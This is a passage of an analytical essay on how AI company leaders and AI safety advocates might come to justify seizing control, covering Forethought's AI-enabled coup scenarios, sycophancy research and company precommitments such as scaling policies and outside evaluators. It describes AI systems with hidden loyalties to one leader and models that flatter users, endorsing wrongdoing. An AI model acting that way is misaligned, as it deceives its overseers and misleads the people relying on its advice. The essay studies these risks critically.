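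Finally, he expects strategies that depend on power to become riskier. Early believers in AGI can make investments that will bring them far more power later. But as others realise what control of AI is worth, people extremely good at winning power struggles will compete for it. He therefore advises the community to put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power. He also says that decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, because the danger will become clearer to everyone.

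Ngo later argued, in what he thought might be the most important point, that someone who believes it's their job to "ensure" that things go well will want to control other people, because unreasonable people could wreck the plan. Attempts at control provoke resistance, which makes the person more worried and so keener on control. Ngo says nobody should think this way unless they are the US president, and perhaps not even then. He says they should aim for contributions that make a good outcome more likely if the wider world cooperates. This is almost the opposite of heroic responsibility, which rules out "other people didn't cooperate" as an excuse.

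Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and readers on LessWrong complained that he hadn't said so. One wrote that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any group in history and would benefit if the safety community had little influence. The commenter thought Ngo was sincere but suspected that he still worked at OpenAI partly because his beliefs suited the company. Ngo added a disclosure and replied that AI companies do seek power, but that everyone already knows this and discounts what they say. A critic answered that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues.

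That is a fair complaint about the post's balance, but it doesn't refute the post. An outsider has good reason to distrust both the company and the people who want to restrain it. A better objection was that Ngo had no evidence for his comparison with other advocacy groups. A reader asked whether environmentalists, who want to reorganise the whole economy, seek less power than the AI safety movement. Ngo replied that he had said "most" groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to rank easily.

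Others argued about MIRI's old hope that one team would use its AI to stop everyone else's. Some said this didn't amount to wanting to take over the world, because the team was supposed to do one limited thing and leave governments in place. Ngo thought this missed his point, which was that MIRI had sought a great deal of power and promised to use it well, and that the world's defences respond to the power regardless of the promise. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the post, that the community should get better at winning power struggles.

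A later reviewer judged that the post had mattered little. The reviewer thought that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties, however cooperatively its advocates behave. This view gained some support in 2026, when the president called a company "Radical Left" over two clauses in a contract.

### When distrust spreads to everyone

In 2024, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, traced the wish for control to the theory of AI risk itself. His essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* starts from the familiar worry that if an AI's values differ even slightly from ours, and it becomes powerful enough to remake the world, we might find the result worthless.

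If even slight differences between an AI's values and ours are dangerous, we should also fear a future designed by our neighbours, whose values differ from ours too, and people can trust only themselves. Carlsmith thinks that some people who worry about AI have absorbed more of this attitude than they realise. It leads from the belief that nobody should build an AI that seizes the world to the belief that somebody with the right values should seize it first.

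He doesn't conclude that the fear of AI is mistaken or that all control is bad, and he supports stopping a machine from killing people. He argues that an AI that took over the world would wrong us by how it treated us, not only by having strange goals. Human morality includes tolerance, fairness and respect for boundaries, which allow people who want different things to live together. He thinks anyone who drops those norms to make sure the right values win has started to behave like the AI they fear.

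The distrust Carlsmith describes follows from a theory about values. Unlike the self-serving beliefs that psychologists have tested, it doesn't depend on having anything to gain. It applies to careful and careless people alike, so more evidence about a rival's safety record wouldn't remove it.

### Telling a bid for control from advocacy

Outsiders can't see motives, but they can read proposals. Three questions about a proposal help to separate a bid for control from ordinary advocacy:

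1. Would the rules bind the people proposing them?
2. Who would hold the new power?
3. Could others take that power back?

None of these is decisive alone. For example, a rule can bind its authors and still hurt their rivals more. One commenter on Ngo's post disagreed with Ngo about the second question, arguing that asking the US government to stop dangerous AI isn't a power grab, because the person asking doesn't end up in charge. Ngo thought that most proposed safety regulation would make "AI safety people" the judges, openly or in effect, of which models companies may build. Both have a point, since the law may put a government agency in charge, but the agency has to hire experts, and they may come from the AI safety movement.

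SB 53, which Anthropic supported, does well on all three. It puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Companies write their own safety plans and must publish them, while state officials receive reports of serious incidents and can sue for penalties, so nobody gains the power to decide who may build AI. California's legislature can amend the law, and Congress could override it. Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic has to change little to comply, because it was already publishing similar plans. If so, supporting the law was an easy gesture or brought a modest commercial advantage, but it hardly gave Anthropic control over AI.

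*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025, is harder to judge. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and forbid some research. MIRI doesn't build the models these limits would affect, so it would lose no revenue, while AI companies would lose a great deal. Governments would gain the new power rather than MIRI, which counts against the charge that MIRI wants control for itself. But they would gain a lot of it, and Ngo described MIRI's current policies as ones that "strongly centralize power".

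The powers the treaty would give governments could be difficult to take back. The restrictions are supposed to last until people can develop AI safely, but somebody has to decide when that is, and governments used to monitoring the world's chips might be slow to do so. Even if the treaty's supporters want nothing for themselves, they may misjudge the people who would enforce it. In the Anthropic case, a federal judge found that the US government had used its national security powers to punish the company for criticising it.

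## How seizing control could come to look like a duty (2025–2026)

Most critics of the AI safety movement accuse it of wanting influence over laws, contracts and sales. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a Forethought report on the more extreme possibility that one person or a small group could use AI to overthrow a government, even in an established democracy. The report is mainly about how AI could make this feasible, but it also suggests how someone who never wanted to rule could end up thinking they had to.

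### Opportunity before motive

Davidson and his co-authors assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to outdo the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think it would add three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to leaders.** AI workers could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and obey only the person in charge.
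- **Hidden loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve a company or government while really serving somebody else.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the use of systems much more powerful than anyone else's, so nobody could keep them in check.

The report names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It calls the risk significant, especially if one project is far ahead of the others or armies rely on fully autonomous AI. But it argues that precautions could make the risk very low if work on them starts early.

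All of this could happen without a leader who sets out to seize power. Executives and heads of state would have everyday reasons to want AI that obeys them, whatever they intend to do later. The report also suggests that leaders might consider a seizure only once they see a clear opportunity. Obedient AI could therefore exist before anyone wants to use it to seize power, and the opportunity could help create that motive. Similarly, dictators in the corruption game thought worse of the other player when they could take more.

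In one of the report's invented scenarios, set in 2030, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Then he starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has all later systems made secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves takes over the country and promises a "more rational governance structure". He could tell himself that he had prevented a war. But he had replaced his researchers before he began to fear the Pentagon, so that fear can't explain why he replaced them.

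### Four small steps

In another hypothetical case, the chief executive of a leading AI company sincerely fears a catastrophe and has no plan to take power.

Her company trains a model that is extremely good at breaking into computer systems. Instead of releasing it, she restricts it to a small team. This is a sensible precaution because criminals would misuse the model, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for withholding GPT-2. Keeping the model private also gives her company an advantage that its rivals can't copy. One way to tell which reason matters more is to check whether the restriction applies to her. Forethought warns that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, for example by saying it makes them more productive. If she uses the model freely to get ahead while telling everyone else it is too dangerous to use, the danger isn't her only reason for restricting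 it.

Next she wants the model to help build its successor. Her board asks for two months to review the plan, but she hears that a careless rival is only weeks behind, so she goes ahead and tells the directors afterwards. She may be right that they understand the technology less well than she does and that waiting would be dangerous, but they might also have said no or replaced her. Her behaviour after the rush would be better evidence of her motives than anything she says during it. If she acted because of the urgency, she should give the directors the full record, let them reverse her decision and agree on a faster procedure for next time. If she calls every later decision an emergency too, she is probably avoiding the board.

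Then the government asks for access. She believes that the officials in charge would use the model to spy on their opponents, which needn't be paranoid, given how the US government treated Anthropic. But the government is also the last institution strong enough to overrule her. It matters whether she refuses openly. Anthropic refused the Department of War publicly, so courts and voters could judge the dispute. They can't do that if an executive pretends that her model is weaker than it is. If she distrusts only these particular officials, she should also be willing to show the model to a court, a legislature or an allied government. If she finds something wrong with every possible overseer, she is more likely objecting to oversight itself.

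By now she has promised several people that her control is temporary. The rival has fallen behind and voters have elected a new government, but she concludes that handing over the system would be reckless because nobody else understands it. She may well be right, partly because she has kept everyone else away from it. Handing it over would also mean losing her position, and she might be prosecuted for what she hid. The best evidence of her motives would be whether, before she had much to lose, she wrote down the conditions for giving control back and let somebody else decide when they were met. Musk told OpenAI's founders in 2017 that his control would "change quickly", but his proposed voting rule would have let him decide when.

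Each step looks modest compared with the one before, though she would probably have rejected the last one if someone had proposed it at the start. The steps also remove, one group at a time, the people who might have told her she was wrong. The chance that a leader takes all four steps depends heavily on whether each one makes the next easier. Suppose one leader in five would take the first step. If one in five of those remaining would take each later step, one leader in 625 would take all four. If the chances instead rise from 20 percent to 40, 60 and 80, about one in 26 would. These figures are invented, but they show why it would help to stop such a leader early, while she still has a board.

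### What insiders say about temptation

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company, but he thinks "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". They have the data centres, the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with many millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what a takeover requires would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control them.

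Amodei is describing what companies could do, not anything he has felt himself. In a passage that Axios summarises, he also says that money and power will tempt the leaders of AI companies to play down the risks and hide warning signs. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how concentrated power had become, "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Fortune reports. Luck may explain why these particular people are in charge, but building a leading AI company takes deliberate effort.

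*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei’s essay as partly a marketing message. The essay’s passage on AI companies fits that reading less well than a warning about rivals would, because it gives regulators a reason to watch Anthropic too. Still, admitting to a danger can make a company look more trustworthy, and the admission did Amodei little harm.

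Amodei also rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, in a passage on regulation that Mowshowitz quotes and criticises in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei's first objection is practical: this attitude leads to a backlash. That wouldn't restrain someone whose AI could defeat any backlash. His stronger objection is that drastic measures coerce people who doubt the danger, and he says there is some chance that those people are right.

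In 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that AI has a "real 'ring of power' dynamic to it, and makes people do crazy things", according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the Ring gives its owner power over others and corrupts anyone who uses it. The wizard Gandalf refuses it because he would want to use it to do good, so it is a better image of a savior's temptation than of greed. In a TED interview with Altman in 2025, Chris Anderson asked about Musk's claim that the Ring had corrupted Altman, and suggested that it might have corrupted Musk too.

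The Decoder describes Altman's remark as a comparison between the Ring and the industry's power struggles, and says that he admitted past mistakes in the same post. But his statement that AI makes "people" do crazy things reveals much less than Brockman and Sutskever did in 2017, when they privately told Musk and Altman that money had stopped them from questioning who would control AGI. The Decoder also reports that the man accused of the attack was probably driven by fear of human extinction. If so, people with no access to advanced AI can also come to believe that a coming catastrophe gives them a duty to break the law.

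Altman also wrote in the post that AI companies must respect democratic procedures, although he expected these to be "messy and slower than we'd like". This is the right thing to promise, because slowness is the chief executive's reason for bypassing her board in the hypothetical case. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* objects that OpenAI has fought legislatures whenever they tried to regulate AI. But lobbying against a bill is part of the democratic process, so it is compatible with what Altman wrote. A harder test would be whether OpenAI obeyed a law that seriously slowed it down while a rival was catching up. In August, Altman went further, warning in an interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say.

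### An adviser that agrees

An executive who has stopped consulting colleagues may still consult her company's AI. Reeves gets the idea of secret loyalties from an AI adviser that only he can use. Many current models would be poor advisers for someone in this position because they are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and flatter them too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models from several companies. When people asked for advice, the models endorsed their actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but 51 percent of the models' responses cleared the poster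 of fault.

The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being in a quarrel where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical reply from an AI. In the second, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic for only some of them.

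| | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, on a 7-point scale | about 2 points higher (62%) | about 1 point higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The table compares people who used the sycophantic AI with people who used a non-sycophantic one, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them surer. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. Participants still rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effect hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI, which suggests that knowing a lot about technology may not protect an executive.

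Cheng and colleagues studied low-stakes personal disputes and asked people, after a single conversation, what they would do. An executive deciding whether to defy a government would normally hear from lawyers, directors and investors, some of whom would object loudly. She would also know about sycophancy and could ask her engineers to reduce it. But she could consult the AI every day for months and choose the version she liked best. The experiments give reason to worry mainly about leaders who have already cut themselves off from other advice.

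The damage comes from trusting the adviser too much. In the invented example above, an insider who believed that seizing control was necessary was right about 8 percent of the time. Suppose she asks an AI that approves 90 percent of justified seizures and, as with the Reddit posts, 51 percent of unjustified ones. If its mistakes are independent of hers, its approval raises the chance that she is right to 14 percent. If she mistakenly thinks it would approve only 10 percent of unjustified seizures, she will put that chance at 45 percent. Asking another copy of the same model would make her more confident but give her very little new evidence, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

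### Reasons for doubt

The emails, depositions and testimony from OpenAI's disputes show people fighting over a company, but none shows an insider planning to take over a government. The scenarios in which an AI executive seizes a country are fictional. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025, says that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. The lack of real examples isn't very reassuring, because plotters would hide their plans and people may not start planning until AI is good enough to make success plausible. But it means that the case for concern rests entirely on reasoning about incentives.

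An attempt to seize control would face several obstacles. Other companies have models of similar power and would notice a rival pulling ahead. Staff can refuse to cooperate, as OpenAI's directors found out in 2023. AI companies also depend on other businesses for chips, data centres and electricity. Anthropic runs some of its models in data centres belonging to Musk, who could presumably cut it off. Mature democracies have rarely suffered military coups, as Davidson points out in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied and wouldn't cooperate. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that anyone could shift the balance of power very far without the losers noticing.

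Nearly everybody would lose out, including some of the current elite, and so would have a reason to resist. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar accepted that this is a strong objection. She replied that AI might advance faster than institutions can respond, that people might be distracted by war or unemployment, and that some of the elite might be content to get richer. It may also be hard to tell a permanent shift of power from ordinary corruption. She added that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Elections would continue, but a small group that controlled the AI would make the decisions that mattered. This could happen without anyone believing they had a duty to seize power.

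These replies depend on AI replacing most human work. Hadshar said she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Until AI can do that work, an executive still needs thousands of people to cooperate, and the ordinary obstacles to seizing control look formidable.

Even if somebody did try to seize control, duty might not be the reason. Kastner's scenario assumes a "power-hungry" chief executive who takes over when the chance comes, and leaves readers to decide how dubious that is. Greed and fear could also explain many of the steps in the hypothetical case. An executive might bypass the board because a delay would lower the share price, or hide a capability because she feared lawsuits. Different motives sometimes lead to different behaviour. Someone who mainly wants money would usually sell a powerful model to as many customers as possible, while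 someone who thinks only she can be trusted with it would give up that revenue and keep it to herself. But withholding a model doesn't prove good intentions, because someone who wants power would withhold it too.

A savior narrative may matter more for recruiting helpers than for motivating the leader. Davidson told AXRP that people who try to dismantle a democracy from within need "plausible ideologies and justifications" that their supporters can rally behind. In an AI company, many of those supporters would have joined to prevent a catastrophe, and they would be more likely to help a leader who promised to prevent one than a leader who wanted to be rich. If AI could do the supporters' work, a purely selfish leader would no longer need the narrative, but a leader with a conscience would still need it to persuade herself that seizing control was right.

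## Promises and rules against taking control alone (2018–2026)

The chief executive in the hypothetical case could try to rule out her last step at the start, while she still thinks it is wrong. This would be a precommitment, a promise or arrangement that limits what someone can do later, when tempted. AI companies have made several since 2018, although most concern dangerous AI rather than people who want control of it.

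A precommitment needs four things to work:

1. People can tell when it applies.
2. Somebody other than the person who made it can see a breach.
3. Breaking it costs that person something.
4. That person can't easily rewrite it.

The last condition matters especially for self-serving belief. A leader who has sincerely changed her mind will think she is updating a rule that no longer makes sense, and sometimes she'll be right. She won't feel that she is breaking her word.

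### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. According to the copy of the Charter in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

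OpenAI's promise to help a rival goes directly against the savior narrative, as does Yudkowsky's rule that a Singularitarian must be willing to let another one build the AI. The promise also has the same loophole as the rule, because OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough. By late 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking about AGI's arrival, and the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the same safety grade as OpenAI. The two companies kept competing, and no outsider could prove that this broke the Charter.

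The Charter survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, reports in its *November update* that the final deal kept the promise to help a rival, which would have lapsed by default under an earlier proposal. But the non-profit lost its right to govern AGI once somebody develops it. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of the non-profit's board could stop the company from releasing a model. This safeguard is stronger than the Charter because state officials can enforce it, but the committee still has to be willing to use its power.

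In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more political than the Charter. They omit the Charter's promise to step aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI has not acted on that promise, but it has not withdrawn it either, since the Charter was still on its website in June. The company often revises such texts. Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it eventually removed the word "safely" from the statement.

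### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic relies more on people's judgment than on written promises. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and gain, in stages, the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. Unlike a written promise, trustees can respond to events that nobody foresaw. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, at least under the 2023 design. Staff and investors could also force the trustees to back down, as they did with OpenAI's board in 2023.

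In April 2026 the Trust gained further powers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and they must approve its choice of reviewers. They cannot veto the safety policy itself. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

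### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the best available test of whether self-imposed limits last. The policy named dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote the company describing this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

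The pledge had an escape clause in a footnote from the start. At first Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic released version 3.0 without the pledge on 24 February 2026.

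Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

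Anthropic added in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company was founded on the same argument, and here used it to justify dropping a limit.

Karnofsky (2026), who moved to Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, gives a reason for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy had put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to take very burdensome measures or even pause. If he is right, a strict promise can itself cause motivated reasoning, because it makes people strongly want to find that its conditions haven't been met.

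The timing fits this worry. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic therefore rewrote its promise as its models neared the thresholds, which is when a precommitment is supposed to hold. This doesn't prove that the company was escaping a particular trigger, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the model's risks anyway.

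Critics were angriest about how Anthropic's staff had described the pledge. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His crew had orders to ignore him if he asked for release, but Anthropic's board could release the company from its policy whenever it liked. Another commenter wrote that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. A third was astonished that so few people mentioned money, since Amodei stood to become a billionaire from the share sale, as did Karnofsky through his marriage.

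Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misleading impression and that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that AI changes fast, so a rigid promise can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong precautions. He doubts that many people made important plans because of the pledge, and says he has seen few specific examples.

Others thought Anthropic had at least been honest. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought that keeping the pledge and using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate the danger of its models. They still worry that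 Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

The pledge lasted 29 months, and nobody outside Anthropic had the power to keep it in force. But the policy did change how the company behaved. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people who try to trick them into helping with weapons. Version 3.0 kept those protections, which took effort and annoyed some customers, but dropped the pledge, which might have made the company fall behind its competitors. A leader tempted to take control would also have to give up a large advantage to keep a promise not to.

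After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still postponed a major training run in November 2026, though no rule required it to. That counts in favor of the people now in charge, but it gives no assurance that they or their successors will do the same next time.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and no competitor will have one soon. The promise covers the right case, because a company that far ahead would be in the best position to overpower everyone else. But it expires when Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, so leaders who wanted to be free of it would only have to overestimate their rivals.

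The other provision applies when Anthropic justifies a decision largely on the grounds that rivals' AI is dangerous anyway. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve risk reports by themselves, but in these cases the board and the Trust must approve them too, which puts an outside check on how the company's leaders judge their rivals.

### Rules for the model

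Anthropic has also tried to build a limit into its AI. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, it asks the model to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, as a soldier or official might refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power is subject to courts or elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

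This could stop an executive who typed in a request, but it would do less against one who controlled the training, because Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model to follow it. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining, even if it concludes that the company's official processes are guilty of extreme misconduct. Claude may then withdraw its help, but it may not deceive or sabotage anyone. This rule makes sense because an AI that fought off its developers whenever it judged them corrupt would be extremely dangerous if its judgement was wrong, but it also means the executive could train the refusal away. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company has others for special uses.

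Other people would therefore have to watch the training. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders and for training that departs from the published constitution. An executive who could edit the records, or choose the AI that reads them, could defeat this plan. Anthropic also recommends that companies with very advanced AI restrict what insiders can do, "up to and including the company's CEO", but it lists this as a measure for the whole industry and doesn't promise to adopt it alone.

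### Letting outsiders in

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, two months before Amodei gave an essay nearly the same title. An open letter cannot force a company to act. The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised in September had a better chance of making a difference, since they would see what went on inside the companies. Later that month both companies also signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators.

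Anthropic has carried out a good part of its promise. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR may then object in public without revealing them.

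Three weeks later, METR published its first report on these terms, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

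OpenAI has done less. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

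In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman pledged. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord is vaguer and so easier to fulfil. OpenAI also faced legal pressure, which can apply whether or not a company has promised anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

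These evaluators mostly look for AI that disobeys. Apollo is studying whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model that helped a chief executive take power would be doing what its developer intended, so it could pass their tests. To detect such a model, evaluators would need to know who can change it, who uses it without restrictions and what instructions those people give it.

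The table applies the four tests.

| Limit | Clear trigger? | Can others see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Who can rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, on concentrating power | No | Rarely | Reputation | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Charter, on helping a rival | Partly | Partly | Reputation | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Needs none | Trustees get briefings | Trustees can choose new directors | A large majority of shareholders |
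| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–2026 | Partly | Partly | Reputation | Anthropic's board, which dropped it |
| Anthropic's promise to delay if far ahead | Partly | Rarely | Reputation | Anthropic's board |
| Claude's constitution | Partly | Refusals yes, retraining rarely | Reputation | Anthropic |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Mostly | Yes, METR can report it | Public criticism | Anthropic |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Partly | Partly | Public criticism | OpenAI |
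| White House accord | No | Partly, through evaluators | None in law | The signatories |

A damaged reputation hurts a company that needs recruits, customers and friendly regulators, but it would matter much less to a leader whose AI had made all of them unnecessary.

### What one person can promise

No head of a leading AI company and no organised group of researchers appears to have made a public, personal pledge not to take control. Sutskever and Brockman asked for an agreement of this sort in 2017, and by Altman's account Musk refused to accept a contractual limit on his control. People in the industry do make personal pledges about money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Perhaps nobody has asked them for a similar promise about power, or perhaps making one publicly would suggest that they had considered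 seizing it.

An insider could still bind herself to some extent. Well before she has a decisive advantage, she could write down the conclusions she would distrust if she ever reached them:

- The board must not find out what the model can do.
- No possible overseer is fit to have access.
- This emergency is the exception to the rule.
- She needs to keep control only a little longer.

This is a version of Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions, except that other people hold a copy. She could name someone outside the company who owns no shares in it, and give that person the right to see the evidence and veto any action based on these conclusions. She could also file the document with her board and agree to resign if she ignored a veto. It would then pass all four tests reasonably well.

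The veto could make a large difference. In the earlier example, the insider was right in only 9 of the 108 cases (8 percent) where she saw a need for control. If the other person is no wiser than she is but makes independent mistakes, they would let through about 8 of the 9 justified seizures and only about 10 of the 99 unjustified ones. Of the seizures both approved, 45 percent would then be justified. If the other person defers to her in half the cases, that figure falls to 14 percent. A loyal friend or a close colleague would therefore be a poor choice to hold the veto.

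This arrangement can restrain only a sincere leader, because one who uses the danger as a pretext won't sign, or will sign and ignore it. Staff can do more about that kind of leader by agreeing in advance which orders they would refuse, such as an order to give a model a hidden loyalty. This works only while the company still needs its staff.

### Does the careful company lose?

The usual objection to such promises and rules is that a company that limits itself will lose to one that doesn't, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on roughly these grounds. Whether the objection holds depends on how much the limit slows the company down. Suppose a careful company and a rival are equally likely to build AGI first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the company wins and 30 percent if the rival does. The overall risk is then 20 percent. If a pledge slows the company down but cuts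 its 10 percent risk to 5 percent, the overall risk still falls as long as the company keeps more than a 40 percent chance of winning.

If the company has underestimated its own risk, which is really 20 percent, the same pledge is worth keeping until the company's chance of winning falls to 25 percent. Leaders who overestimate their own safety will therefore give up their pledges too early. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on them.

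A company can also make a conditional promise that still constrains it. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, would have let a company continue if its rivals did, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because the evidence of danger is rarely so clear. The disclosure requirement would still have made the exception embarrassing to use and alerted the people who could do something about the rivals.

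The objection applies mainly to promises to slow down. A promise not to take control hardly slows a company down. It can train models just as fast if it logs what its chief executive does with them, tells its directors what the models can do, and requires two people to approve any change to a model's loyalties. Such promises are also easier to word. Anthropic found that it couldn't say exactly when a model becomes dangerous, but it is usually clear whether an executive has hidden a model from the board.

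If a believer fears that someone with fewer scruples will take control unless she does, her promise still lets her warn governments, publish what she knows and defend her own systems. It rules out only taking power herself. Giving up that option would be a real loss if the threat were genuine and nothing else could stop it, but she made the promise because she can't be sure of either.

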